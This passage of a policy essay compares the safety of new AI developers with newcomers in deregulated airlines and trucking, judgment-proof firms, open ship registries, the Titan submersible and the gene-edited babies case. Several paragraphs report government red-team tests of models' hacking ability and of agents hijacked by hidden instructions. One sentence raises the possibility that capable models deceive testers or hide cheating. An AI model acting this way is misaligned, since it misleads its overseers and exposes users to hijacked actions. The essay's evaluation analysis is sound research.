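Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised to publish a framework when they signed the Seoul commitments, but the institute had found none from either company by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Two months later, Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 more cautiously than its lack of a published framework would suggest. xAI had a framework, but it did not prevent the image scandal.

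Chinese researchers are also doing work that DeepSeek and Moonshot could use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, examines whether models copy themselves to other computers and how agents change as they expand their own memory and tools. It also proposes countermeasures, including one that sets attacking and defending systems against each other to repair software flaws. This research could make DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models safer only if the companies applied such methods to them.

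### Why less capable models are hard to judge

A newcomer's clean record may only mean that its models were too weak to do serious damage. In the joint test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable American models succeeded in an average of 20 out of 41. Even if no developer had any safeguards, Moonshot would have caused fewer successful attacks of this kind.

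The difference in general capability is also large. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. The gap can be smaller in particular fields. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a Claude model from February.

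A weaker model can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one if its safeguards are bad enough. The two institutes asked models to take over a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the best two American models succeeded in six and seven of ten with their outside safeguards off. The American models' average success rate of 65% would fall below Kimi K3's 10% only if their safeguards blocked more than about 85% of attempts. The 85% figure is rough because each model made only ten attempts and the network had no active defenders.

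A less capable model can also look less safe than a stronger one built with the same methods. For example, an agent may obey a hidden instruction because it does not recognise the trick. Some of DeepSeek's susceptibility to hijacking in 2025 may therefore have come from weaker reasoning, and could disappear as its models improve. Other problems could get worse, because a model needs a certain level of skill before it can deceive its testers or hide its cheating.

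Evaluators can partly correct for differences in capability by comparing models of similar ability. CAISI's safeguard tests included Claude Opus 4.6, which has about the same hacking ability as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions at a much higher rate than the American models. Lower capability is unlikely to explain that difference, but filters might explain part of it, because Claude was tested with its external filters on and GLM-5.2 had none.

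## What happened when new airlines and trucking firms entered

The AI industry is too young to show whether newcomers cause more of the worst accidents, but airlines and trucking firms have much longer records. The United States opened both industries to new companies around 1980 but kept regulating their safety, so researchers could compare newcomers with established firms under broadly the same rules.

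Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It had not let in a new trunkline (a large national airline) for decades. Congress then phased out these controls. McKenzie (1991) stresses in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* that Congress never deregulated safety, which remained the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Oster and Zorn explain in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* that critics still worried the new jet airlines would lack the established airlines' experience.

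The rules stayed in place, but enforcement weakened. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage (1990) count 60 large jet airlines in 1978 and 148 in 1985. The FAA's staff shrank until 1984, and the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The FAA admitted that it had mostly neglected routine inspections because certifying new airlines took so much time.

### Three fatal accidents

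The most alarming evidence about the new airlines comes from *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989). Barnett and Higgins calculated the death risk per flight, the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die. They counted a crash as one if it killed everyone on board and as a half if it killed half the passengers.

From 1979 to 1986, this risk was 1 in 11.8 million on established American airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines, according to Rose's (1991) research review, *Fear of Flying?* The risk on the new airlines was about 14 times as high as on the established ones, or 12 times as high as on the trunklines alone.

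Only three of the 19 newcomers had a fatal accident, and each had one. For a count of three rare, independent events, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. The newcomers' true risk could therefore have been from about 1 in 4.2 million to 1 in 300,000, or roughly 3 to 40 times that of the established airlines. This calculation is rough because it treats the three crashes as equally deadly and the established airlines' rate as exact.

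Bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Three crashes and a death risk of 1 in 870,000 imply that the newcomers made at most 2.6 million flights. Established airlines had 0.22 fatal accidents per million departures over nearly the same period. At that rate, 2.6 million flights would produce about 0.6 fatal accidents on average, with about a 2% chance of three or more.

The other 16 airlines' clean records are only weak evidence that they were safe. If all 19 airlines had been the same size and equally dangerous, with three fatal accidents expected among them, each would have had an 85% chance of avoiding one, and about 16 would be expected to have clean records. The data therefore can't distinguish 19 moderately dangerous airlines from 16 safe ones and three very dangerous ones.

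Barnett and Higgins concluded that the new airlines had cut the recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half. McKenzie objects that this assumes the established airlines would have been just as safe without deregulation. Most of the growth in traffic went to those airlines, and the extra experience may have made them safer. He adds that regulators were already becoming more lenient before 1978, so some new airlines might have entered anyway.

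### Why other studies found no gap

Kanafani and Keeler (1989) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They compared maintenance spending, FAA inspections, near collisions in the air and accidents at 25 new airlines and 20 established ones from 1982 to 1985. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, reports that the study could not establish that the newcomers were less safe. Their average accident rate was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was weak evidence that they spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near collisions.

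Two other studies from 1989 help explain the disagreement. Oster and Zorn found no significant difference on five of six general safety measures, but a large one in fatal accidents. Evans studied 105 airlines and found that newcomers had fewer accidents than established ones, after allowing for other differences between them.

| Study | Period | Measure | New airlines | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
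| Barnett and Higgins | 1979–86 | Death risk per flight | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Accidents caused by pilot error, per million departures | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Kanafani and Keeler | 1982–85 | All accidents | Higher, but not significantly | – |
| Evans | 1970–87 | All accidents | 44% of the established airlines' rate | – |
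| Savage | 1991–95 | Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures | 7.59 | 5.05 |

The studies disagree partly because they count different events. An airline accident is any event that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages an aircraft, so a passenger breaking a leg in turbulence counts as one. In Rose's (1990) data for *Profitability and Product Quality*, accidents of all kinds were about eight times as common as fatal ones. Counting all accidents gives researchers more data, but an airline could have an average number of minor accidents and still be unusually likely to have a deadly crash.

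Kanafani and Keeler's result also doesn't show that the two groups were equally safe. Accident rates varied so much among their 25 newcomers that even a fairly large average difference might not have been statistically significant.

The studies also disagree about which airlines were new. Kanafani and Keeler counted Braniff and Continental as new because both had restarted after bankruptcy. They also counted Southwest as new but Pacific Southwest as established, although both had flown within a single state before deregulation. Other studies included World Airways, a former charter company. It had only two accidents from 1981 to 1985, but it flew so little that its fatal accident rate was 51 per million departures, high enough to greatly change a small group's average.

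Evans suggested that newcomers had fewer accidents because the FAA watched newly certified airlines more closely. This is compatible with the shortage of inspectors, since certifying newcomers kept the FAA from its routine work. If Evans was right, the newcomers' good record depended partly on close oversight that the FAA could not sustain.

The evidence that new airlines were less safe is clearer for those that entered later. Savage found that from 1991 to 1995, new airlines had 50% more accidents and incidents per departure than established ones, and more near collisions, though their pilots broke air traffic rules less often. He calls this a quick analysis, but a government study also found that jet airlines less than five years old had more incidents and more enforcement actions against them. In 1996, a DC-9 flown by ValuJet, one of the new airlines, crashed near Miami, killing everyone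 on board.

Together, the studies suggest that in the early 1980s new airlines avoided ordinary accidents about as well as established airlines did, but were worse at avoiding fatal accidents. How much worse is very uncertain.

### Flying kept getting safer

Entry did not make flying as a whole more dangerous. Rose reports that the average accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. The death risk on domestic jets, including those of new airlines, fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71% on established airlines, which is hard to reconcile with widespread cuts in essential maintenance.

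With another decade of data, Savage found that accidents per departure had stopped falling after 1980. He attributed this mainly to a lack of major new safety technology, and doubted that deregulation caused it. Deaths per mile kept falling, partly because journeys became longer and most of the danger is in takeoff and landing.

The newcomers also had limited effect on safety because they remained small. They made about 145,000 departures a year in the early 1990s, compared with 5.8 million by established airlines. Savage estimates that replacing them with established airlines would have saved 1.3 lives a year. After adding the effects of financial pressure and of small commuter aircraft replacing jets, he attributes 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year to deregulation. He compares this with 200 to 300 lives saved because cheaper flights drew people away from the roads.

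An AI newcomer's effect on safety may be out of proportion to its size. An airline crash mostly harms the people on board, whereas a small developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model for anyone to use. Cheaper flights also replaced some driving, which is more dangerous, but cheaper AI does not necessarily replace anything riskier.

### Profits and accidents

A new company may be less safe because it is short of money. Rose tested this idea on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, comparing each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking low profits that result from accidents for a cause of them.

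A margin five percentage points higher, such as 10% instead of 5%, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The effect was strongest at smaller airlines and close to zero at the largest. In the basic analysis, the result for all accidents was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

Some managers may be good at both making money and preventing accidents, so Rose also compared each airline with its own average over time. When an airline became less profitable, it tended to have more accidents the following year. The relationship was stronger in this comparison, so lasting differences between managers can't explain it.

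Savage points out that three quarters of the data come from before deregulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, profitable airlines may have become safer because they could afford the latest jets sooner, even if less profitable airlines did not cut training or maintenance.

Pilots' accounts suggest that airlines did make such cuts in the 1980s. In a 1986 survey by their union, 10% said their airline frequently pressured them to break the rules by flying with faulty equipment, and another 40% said it sometimes did. Pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say maintenance and training had suffered. The union was not neutral, but it had no obvious reason to make the loss-making airlines look worse than the others.

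A company near bankruptcy may also take more risks because its owners have little left to lose. But Moses and Savage note that a troubled airline usually hopes for a buyer, and an accident would lower its price. They also suggest that a new airline might spend extra on safety to build a reputation. This incentive was probably weak, because passengers soon forget accidents. After 13 fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airlines involved lost an estimated 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months.

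### New trucking firms crash about twice as often

Trucking provides far more data than aviation, because thousands of new firms start each year and crashes are common. Congress made entry much easier in 1980. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) reported in *The New Entrant Safety Review Report to Congress* (2017) that about 34,000 firms a year entered interstate trucking or bus service from 2011 to 2015. Most are tiny, and a new firm with four vehicles is relatively large.

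A federal programme that began in 2003 requires every new firm to pass a safety audit. The audit comes after the firm has started work, within 12 months for firms that carry goods. Auditors check whether the firm has basic safety procedures. In 2015, 82% of firms passed.

In *New Entrant Training and Testing*, Stowe (2024) compares about 174,000 firms that completed the programme between 2015 and 2020 with four times as many randomly chosen established firms of similar size. In the two years after completing it, the new firms had 8.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 4.26 for the established firms. The rates for fatal crashes were 0.26 and 0.14 per 100 vehicles, respectively.

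Chance can't explain differences this large in such big groups, and the firms' small size can't explain them either. The main weakness is that the rates are per vehicle, not per mile. If new firms drive each truck farther than established firms do, they would have more crashes per truck even if they drove just as safely, but they would have to drive each truck about twice as far to explain the whole difference.

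A minority of new trucking firms may cause many of the crashes. In 2015, firms still in the programme had 3.3 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 2.1 for other firms, but the rate was 7.1 for those in the programme that inspectors had repeatedly caught with unfit drivers or vehicles. FMCSA therefore asked Congress to let it stop auditing every new firm and concentrate on the ones with warning signs. AI regulators could use a similar approach, but they would have to identify warning signs before a disaster without thousands of smaller accidents to learn from.

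### Do new firms learn?

Corsi and Fanara (1988) argued in *Deregulation, New Entrants, and the Safety Learning Curve* that trucking firms become safer with practice. They divided firms that inspectors had reviewed between 1986 and 1988 into three groups by age. The newest firms, with up to about three years' experience, had the most crashes per mile and were the least likely to control drivers' hours, inspect vehicles properly or train drivers in safety.

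A larger study, the Volpe Center's *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998), only partly confirmed this. It used more than 23,000 reviews and found that breaches of safety rules became steadily less common as firms got older, but crashes did not follow this pattern. In one analysis, the oldest firms had the fewest crashes per mile, though the newest did not have the most. In another, the oldest firms had more crashes per vehicle than the newest.

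Inaccurate start dates may have hidden a tendency for firms to have fewer crashes as they gained experience. The researchers measured each firm's age from when it appeared in the federal register, then checked this by surveying a sample of newly registered firms. Those that worked across state lines had already been doing so for an average of three years. Many firms counted as new were therefore experienced, which would make the new and old groups look more alike.

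More recent figures also show new firms improving. In 2014, inspectors ordered a driver or vehicle off the road in 29.6% of inspections during a firm's first month in the programme, but in 22.6% during its eighteenth. The rate for established firms was 15.7%. Some of the improvement may have come from bad firms closing rather than from firms learning.

### The Montana training trials

If inexperience causes crashes, training should prevent some of them. FMCSA paid for two trials of such training in Montana and describes them in *Overview of Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Safety Training Research* (2015).

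In 2005 and 2006, trainers gave 221 new firms half a day of individual training, mostly on the safety regulations. They then asked the firms to prepare the paperwork for a safety audit as homework and go through it in a mock audit, and about half did. Over the next three and a half years, the trained firms had 0.060 to 0.065 crashes per driver, whether or not they did the homework, compared with 0.112 for about 6,400 untrained new firms in nearby states.

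In the second trial, from 2010 to 2012, firms' owners or managers trained in groups and also got business advice. Stowe reports that trained firms had 0.067 crashes per driver, about 21% fewer than the comparison group's 0.085, but the difference was significant only at the 90% confidence level. Trained firms were also less likely to go out of business, with 6.5% becoming inactive within 600 days, compared with 22.5% of the others.

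Both trials were voluntary, so the results may owe more to which firms accepted the training than to the training itself. An owner who gives up half a day to learn the safety rules probably already cares about safety. The second trial also left out the 39 firms that started the mock audit but did not complete it, which made this problem worse. FMCSA found that trained firms also did better than Montana firms that had declined the training, but that would be expected if careful owners were more likely to accept.

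In the first trial, firms that skipped the homework did no better in roadside inspections than untrained firms, but they had almost as few crashes as firms that did the homework. The training may have reduced crashes without improving compliance. Or Montana's roads may be less dangerous than those in the comparison states, or the volunteers may have been safer drivers from the start.

Fewer firms also volunteer when they see little reason to take part. During the second trial, FMCSA relaxed the audit requirements and was slow to carry out audits, and the share of firms that agreed to training dropped from 59% to 8%. A voluntary scheme for new AI developers could likewise attract those that need it least, and lose even some of them when enforcement weakens.

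### Inexperience, thin finances or risk tolerance

New firms could be more dangerous because they lack experience, are short of money or have owners who accept more risk. The data provide some evidence for the first two explanations but almost none that isolates the third.

Inexperience could explain several of the findings. New airlines had nearly four times the trunklines' rate of accidents caused by pilot error, and new trucking firms break fewer rules as they get older. In Rose's data, airlines had about a fifth fewer fatal accidents for each additional billion miles they had flown. There is no obvious reason for a firm's tolerance for risk to decline steadily with practice, although the firms that take the most risk may close sooner.

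Money matters too, since the same airline had more accidents after financially bad years. Rose could not tell whether this was because the airline lacked cash, had little left to lose or cared less about its future reputation. But finances probably explain only a small part of the newcomers' fatal accidents. Her highest estimate, which is for smaller airlines and very imprecise, is that a profit margin ten percentage points lower goes with about 80% more fatal accidents. The new airlines' fatal accident rate was four times the established airlines', so their margins would have had to be about 24 points lower to explain the whole difference. From 1981 to 1986, the smallest airlines in her sample had margins only about three points below those of the largest.

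None of these studies measured risk tolerance directly. Kanafani and Keeler's maintenance figures come closest, and they show no sign that new airlines were generally reckless. The trucking firms that inspectors repeatedly caught with unfit vehicles are more likely to have been reckless, but an owner might run a truck with bad brakes out of ignorance, poverty or indifference, and the inspection record would be the same in each case.

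These causes may matter to different degrees in AI. Several new developers began with experienced researchers, and some have far more money than any new airline or trucking firm had, so risk tolerance could explain more of the differences between them. Experience may also help a developer less than it helps an airline. ValuJet flew a type of aircraft that other airlines had used for decades, and the FAA had to certify both the aircraft and its pilots. A new AI developer builds its own model, and even its most experienced staff may not know how that model will behave.

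A compulsory test would help separate inexperience from the other causes, because careless owners would have to take it too. In 2012 Congress told regulators to make new trucking firms pass a written exam before they start. By 2024 the exam still did not exist, and Stowe described it as ten years late. Once it is in place, researchers could compare firms that started just before the requirement with those that started just after. If crashes fell sharply, with no change in the firms' finances or in who entered, lack of knowledge would probably explain much of the gap.

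## Firms with little to lose, ship registries and builders outside the rules

Struggling airlines may have had more accidents because they had little left to lose. Economists call this incentive the judgment-proof problem. A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, so a victim who wins in court can't collect the full amount.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how having little to lose weakens a firm's reasons to be careful. Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets and a 0.2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm. A safety measure would cut that chance to 0.1%.

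1. The expected harm to society falls by 0.1% of $1 billion, or $1 million a year.
2. The firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability falls by only 0.1% of $10 million, or $10,000.
3. If the measure costs $200,000 a year, it is worth five times its cost to society, but the firm would be $190,000 worse off for adopting it.

Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the firm would need $200 million in assets before the measure paid for itself. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, so the measure would remove all of its expected liability instead of half. The measure would then be worth adopting for a firm with $100 million in assets, but still not for one with $10 million.

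Firms with limited assets can also be drawn into activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage.

### Insurance and other remedies

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover for the firm in the example would cost $2 million a year at a fair price (0.2% of $1 billion). Only 1% of that premium would protect the firm's own assets, and the rest would pay for harm that the firm could otherwise leave its victims to bear.

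A government can make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check whether the firm has adopted the safety measure, it can offer a premium $1 million lower, and the firm will spend $200,000 to get it. If the insurer can't check, the firm pays the same premium however careless it is, and may take less care than an uninsured firm, which risks its own $10 million. Shavell notes that an insurer may find it hard to judge the training of a nuclear plant's operators, for example. Even so, compulsory insurance discourages firms from operating if their business is worth less than the harm they can expect to cause.

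Governments can instead require a minimum level of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that this may shut out firms that ought to operate. The firm in the example could easily pay for the harm it is expected to cause, $1 million or $2 million a year, but a $1 billion asset requirement would exclude it. Regulators can also set safety standards directly, if they know what to require, and criminal penalties can deter owners who have no more money to lose.

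### Making a firm judgment-proof on purpose

Rich companies can organise themselves so that victims can't reach their money. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe New York taxi owners who split large fleets into companies with two or three cabs each. Each company's main asset was its taxi licence, then worth about $275,000, and the owners borrowed so much against the licences that little remained for accident victims. Similarly, after an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the oil company Elf Aquitaine began giving up ownership of its oil before ships carried it to American refineries.

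Che and Spier show that paying victims before lenders can lead a borrower to take less care. In their example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a licence and expects to earn $200. Extra care would cost the owner the equivalent of $18 and cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. If the lender has first claim on the licence, it charges no interest. The owner then has $200 at stake, and the extra care saves $20 on average. If victims come first, the lender charges at least 11%. This leaves the owner with only about $167 at stake, so the extra care saves less than it costs. Che and Spier therefore favour giving lenders priority up to a limit. The same issue would arise if an AI developer borrowed heavily against its chips.

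Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked across the American economy for evidence that companies avoid liability in this way. Workers exposed to a dangerous substance may not fall ill for decades, so a large company can hand the dangerous work to a small firm that may no longer exist when the claims arrive. The study used regression analysis to examine the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when courts were becoming more willing to hold employers liable. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies outsourcing risky activities.

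That estimate is open to doubt. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) argues that comparisons between industries can confuse the effect of liability with other differences between them. New firms may also enter a market for ordinary commercial reasons after liability rises, even if every firm can pay its debts. Che and Spier mention a later study that found the opposite pattern in the oil industry, where companies brought more operations in-house.

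Evidence on pollution is similarly mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found that American states with strict liability had fewer and less severe accidental releases of toxic substances. In those states, smaller firms were associated with more releases, which suggests that they may have specialised in riskier work, but the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

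### A test on Texas oil producers

The best evidence comes from a change in Texas law. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner should plug it with cement to keep it from contaminating groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars per well, and a producer that goes bankrupt can leave the work to the state. In June 2001 Texas extended an earlier, partial rule to require a bond from every producer. Most small producers meet such a requirement by buying a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay for cleanup, up to a fixed limit, if the producer fails. Insurers charge more to producers with weak finances or bad safety records.

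Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas's staggered introduction of the rule as a natural experiment. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the company had first applied for a licence, not on how safe it was. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers that already needed a bond with the output of those that didn't need one yet.

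Three fifths of these companies earned less than about $250,000 a year. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, gives the share of producers leaving the industry each year, counted from March to February.

| Producers by size | 2001 | 2002 (bond introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
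| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The requirement pushed about 6% of producers out at once, almost 70% more than would normally have left. Those that left were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut output by about 4%, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

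After the requirement took effect, the number of wells that departing producers abandoned fell from about 16 a month to about three. Relative to the number of leases they had operated, it fell by 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers accounted for this improvement, while large ones hardly changed.

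Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%. This figure is less certain than the others because Boomhower could not match blowouts reliably to companies and had to use statewide totals. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, he estimated a fall of 51%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 97%. Texas's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, so they probably do not explain the improvement.

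The bonds did not solve the problem permanently. Texas had nearly 8,900 abandoned wells without a solvent owner in May 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2025) and a record high of more than 11,000 by April 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans*, 2026). One likely reason is that the bonds were small. The 2001 law let a producer with 100 or more wells post a single bond of $250,000, or $250 a well for a producer with 1,000.

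Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, also find that oil and gas producers often transfer low-revenue wells, especially to companies with lower revenue, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged later. The study covers California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026). The buyers may run old wells more cheaply, but they also have less to lose by abandoning them.

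### Which AI developers have little to lose

Boomhower compared small producers with large ones, not new producers with old ones. An AI newcomer resembles the small Texas producers if its assets are small compared with the harm it could cause, as with a start-up that publishes the weights of a powerful model and earns little money. If criminals used its model in a hacking campaign that caused $10 billion in damage, and a court held the company responsible, a start-up with $100 million could pay only 1% of the damage, while Amazon or Meta could pay all of it.

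Rich owners can have a lot to lose from a disaster, but less than their wealth suggests, because shareholders can normally lose only what they have invested. Courts seldom let victims take an owner's other property. A founder who keeps most of their fortune in the company still has a lot to lose. xAI belongs to SpaceX, so a disaster at xAI could at least reduce the value of Elon Musk's SpaceX shares, even if the two businesses were legally separate. A billionaire who puts 2% of their fortune into an independent AI start-up risks little more than that 2%.

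A wealthy Chinese developer could still be judgment-proof in an American court if it had no assets in the United States. State-backed developers might also claim immunity as part of a foreign government.

If a catastrophe is large enough, even a very large developer could pay for only a small share of the harm. A disaster that killed 10 million people would cause $100 trillion in harm if each death counted as a $10 million loss. A company worth $1 trillion could pay 1% of that, the same share as the firm with $10 million in Shavell's problem. Liability can therefore give Amazon a stronger reason than a start-up to prevent a $10 billion accident, but it gives neither of them nearly enough reason to prevent the worst ones. Governments have to rely on rules that apply before the harm happens to prevent those.

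A compulsory bond for AI developers might still be useful for medium-sized disasters, and it could force out the weakest companies, as a similar requirement did in Texas. But insurers in Texas could count wells, estimate the cost of plugging each one and look up a producer's violations. Insurers of AI developers would have no comparable record for pricing a loss of control over AI. A bond set too high could also keep out careful start-ups without a rich backer.

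### Ships that choose their regulator

A company with plenty of assets may still prefer a lenient regulator, and shipowners can choose one more easily than companies in any other industry. International law lets each country decide which ships may fly its flag, and a ship on the high seas is subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies. Many countries accept only ships with some tie to their own citizens or companies, but open registries, which critics call flags of convenience, accept foreign-owned ships.

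1. A shipowner in Greece sets up a Liberian company that owns a single ship. If the ship causes damage, the owner's other ships are usually out of reach.
2. The company registers the ship with Liberia and pays fees and a tax based on its size. It avoids some taxes at home and can hire a crew of any nationality.
3. Liberia must make sure the ship meets international safety conventions. In practice it relies on a classification society, a private organisation that inspects ships and certifies their design and condition, and the shipowner pays for the inspection.

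Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the three largest open registries, which together cover more than 40% of the world's merchant shipping by carrying capacity. A registry earns more when it attracts more ships, so it has a reason to be lenient. An owner who dislikes one registry's demands can move to another in a few days.

*Flag States and Safety* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) compared casualties by flag for 1997 to 1999. Open registries had worse records as a group, but they varied widely, and the newer ones tended to be the worst. A new registry has few customers and little reputation to protect, so leniency may be the easiest thing it can offer.

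Other evidence suggests that the flag itself now matters much less. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009) analysed about 26,500 inspections in ports around the Indian Ocean and found that a ship's age and the classification society that had certified it explained most of the differences in detentions. European inspectors publish a white list of flags with low detention rates, and Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas have been on it for years, but Panama fell from the white list to the grey one in 2023.

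Port inspections are probably an important reason the large open registries improved. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports under shared rules. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, and can ban a ship they have detained repeatedly. They inspect high-risk ships about every six months but may not inspect low-risk ones for two years or more. A ship's flag affects its risk rating, so one careless owner can cause delays for every other customer of the same registry. This gives the registry a commercial reason to expel unsafe ships.

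Open registries raised their standards to keep their customers out of trouble in port, though not always to the level of the strictest countries. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre called this a race to the middle in *Flagging Standards* (2006). The share of inspected ships that the Paris group detained fell from about 9% around 2000 to about 3% in the mid-2010s. This trend is only rough evidence, because the group also changed how it chose ships to inspect.

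Studies of individual ships give a better idea of what inspections achieve. Using Swedish data, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) found 63% fewer defects at a ship's next inspection. Some of this drop may have happened anyway, since a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection is likely to look better at the next. Knapp and Franses (2007) looked at accidents instead and estimated that one inspection lowers the probability of a very serious casualty by about 5%. Inspections therefore seem to reduce the defects inspectors find considerably more than they reduce very serious accidents.

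Ports also help with the judgment-proof problem. Under an international convention, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance against pollution claims, and ports in member countries can demand proof of insurance from ships under any flag.

AI laws that apply wherever a developer offers its model work like port inspections. But a ship has to enter a port to unload, whereas anyone can download open weights without any inspection. Some ships also avoid inspection. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers carrying Russian oil have stayed away from Western ports and insurers, and many have registered in countries with little capacity for oversight, such as Gabon and the Comoros. Some have used registries that do not legally exist.

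### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company founded in 2009, rejected outside certification altogether, which went further than choosing a lenient regulator. It built a submersible, Titan, with a hull made of carbon fibre, an unusual material for crewed deep dives, and charged customers to visit the wreck of the Titanic. On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded on the way down, killing all five people inside, including chief executive Stockton Rush.

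The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in August 2025 that the disaster was preventable and that OceanGate's procedures for designing, certifying, maintaining and inspecting Titan were inadequate. Titan had no registration, government certificate or approval from a classification society. OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists" and dived in international waters, where American passenger rules did not clearly apply. The investigators found that neither US nor international regulations dealt adequately with vessels like Titan.

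OceanGate had received several warnings. David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, reported safety problems in January 2018. The company fired and later sued him. Lochridge complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers, and the investigators considered the agency's slow response a missed chance for the government to intervene early. In March 2018, more than three dozen people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning Rush that the company's experimental approach could end in catastrophe. Rush argued publicly that certification slowed innovation.

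The last warning came after a dive in July 2022, when people on board heard a loud bang and sensors recorded a change in how Titan's hull responded to pressure. The company did not investigate properly and kept diving the following year. It was also short of money, and it left the submersible outdoors through a Canadian winter.

OceanGate stopped operating after the disaster. The Coast Guard's investigators recommended stricter rules for submersibles and said they would have referred Rush to prosecutors if he had survived.

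Rush risked his own life on Titan's dives, so the judgment-proof problem does not explain his choices well. He seems to have believed that the vessel was safe, and larger fines or compulsory insurance might not have changed his mind, although an insurer could have refused to cover Titan. A regulator with the power to forbid the dives would have been more reliable.

### Gene-edited babies in China

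In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He described the experiment at a summit in Hong Kong a few days later and revealed that another woman was pregnant. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent the father's infection from passing to a child, so the babies faced the risks of editing for little medical benefit.

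Chinese regulations from 2003 banned the use of genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy but specified no criminal penalty. Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged an ethical approval, raised his own funds and deliberately avoided supervision. He told the Hong Kong audience that his university had not known about the experiment.

Several foreign scientists had known about the plan. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University later said he had told He early in 2018 that it was reckless. Neither Porteus nor the others alerted the authorities. Porteus had assumed his criticism would stop He, and there was no obvious international body to tell.

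The university dismissed He, and a Shenzhen court sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Implanting gene-edited embryos has been a specific crime in China since March 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

Nearly every other scientist with the necessary skills had held back, so He Jiankui is a clear example of the unilateralist's curse. Both he and Rush heard private objections from people who understood the danger but could not stop them. An AI developer's staff and rivals may likewise be the first to see a problem, and their warnings will be more useful if they can take them to someone with the authority to act.

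### What a list of disasters leaves out

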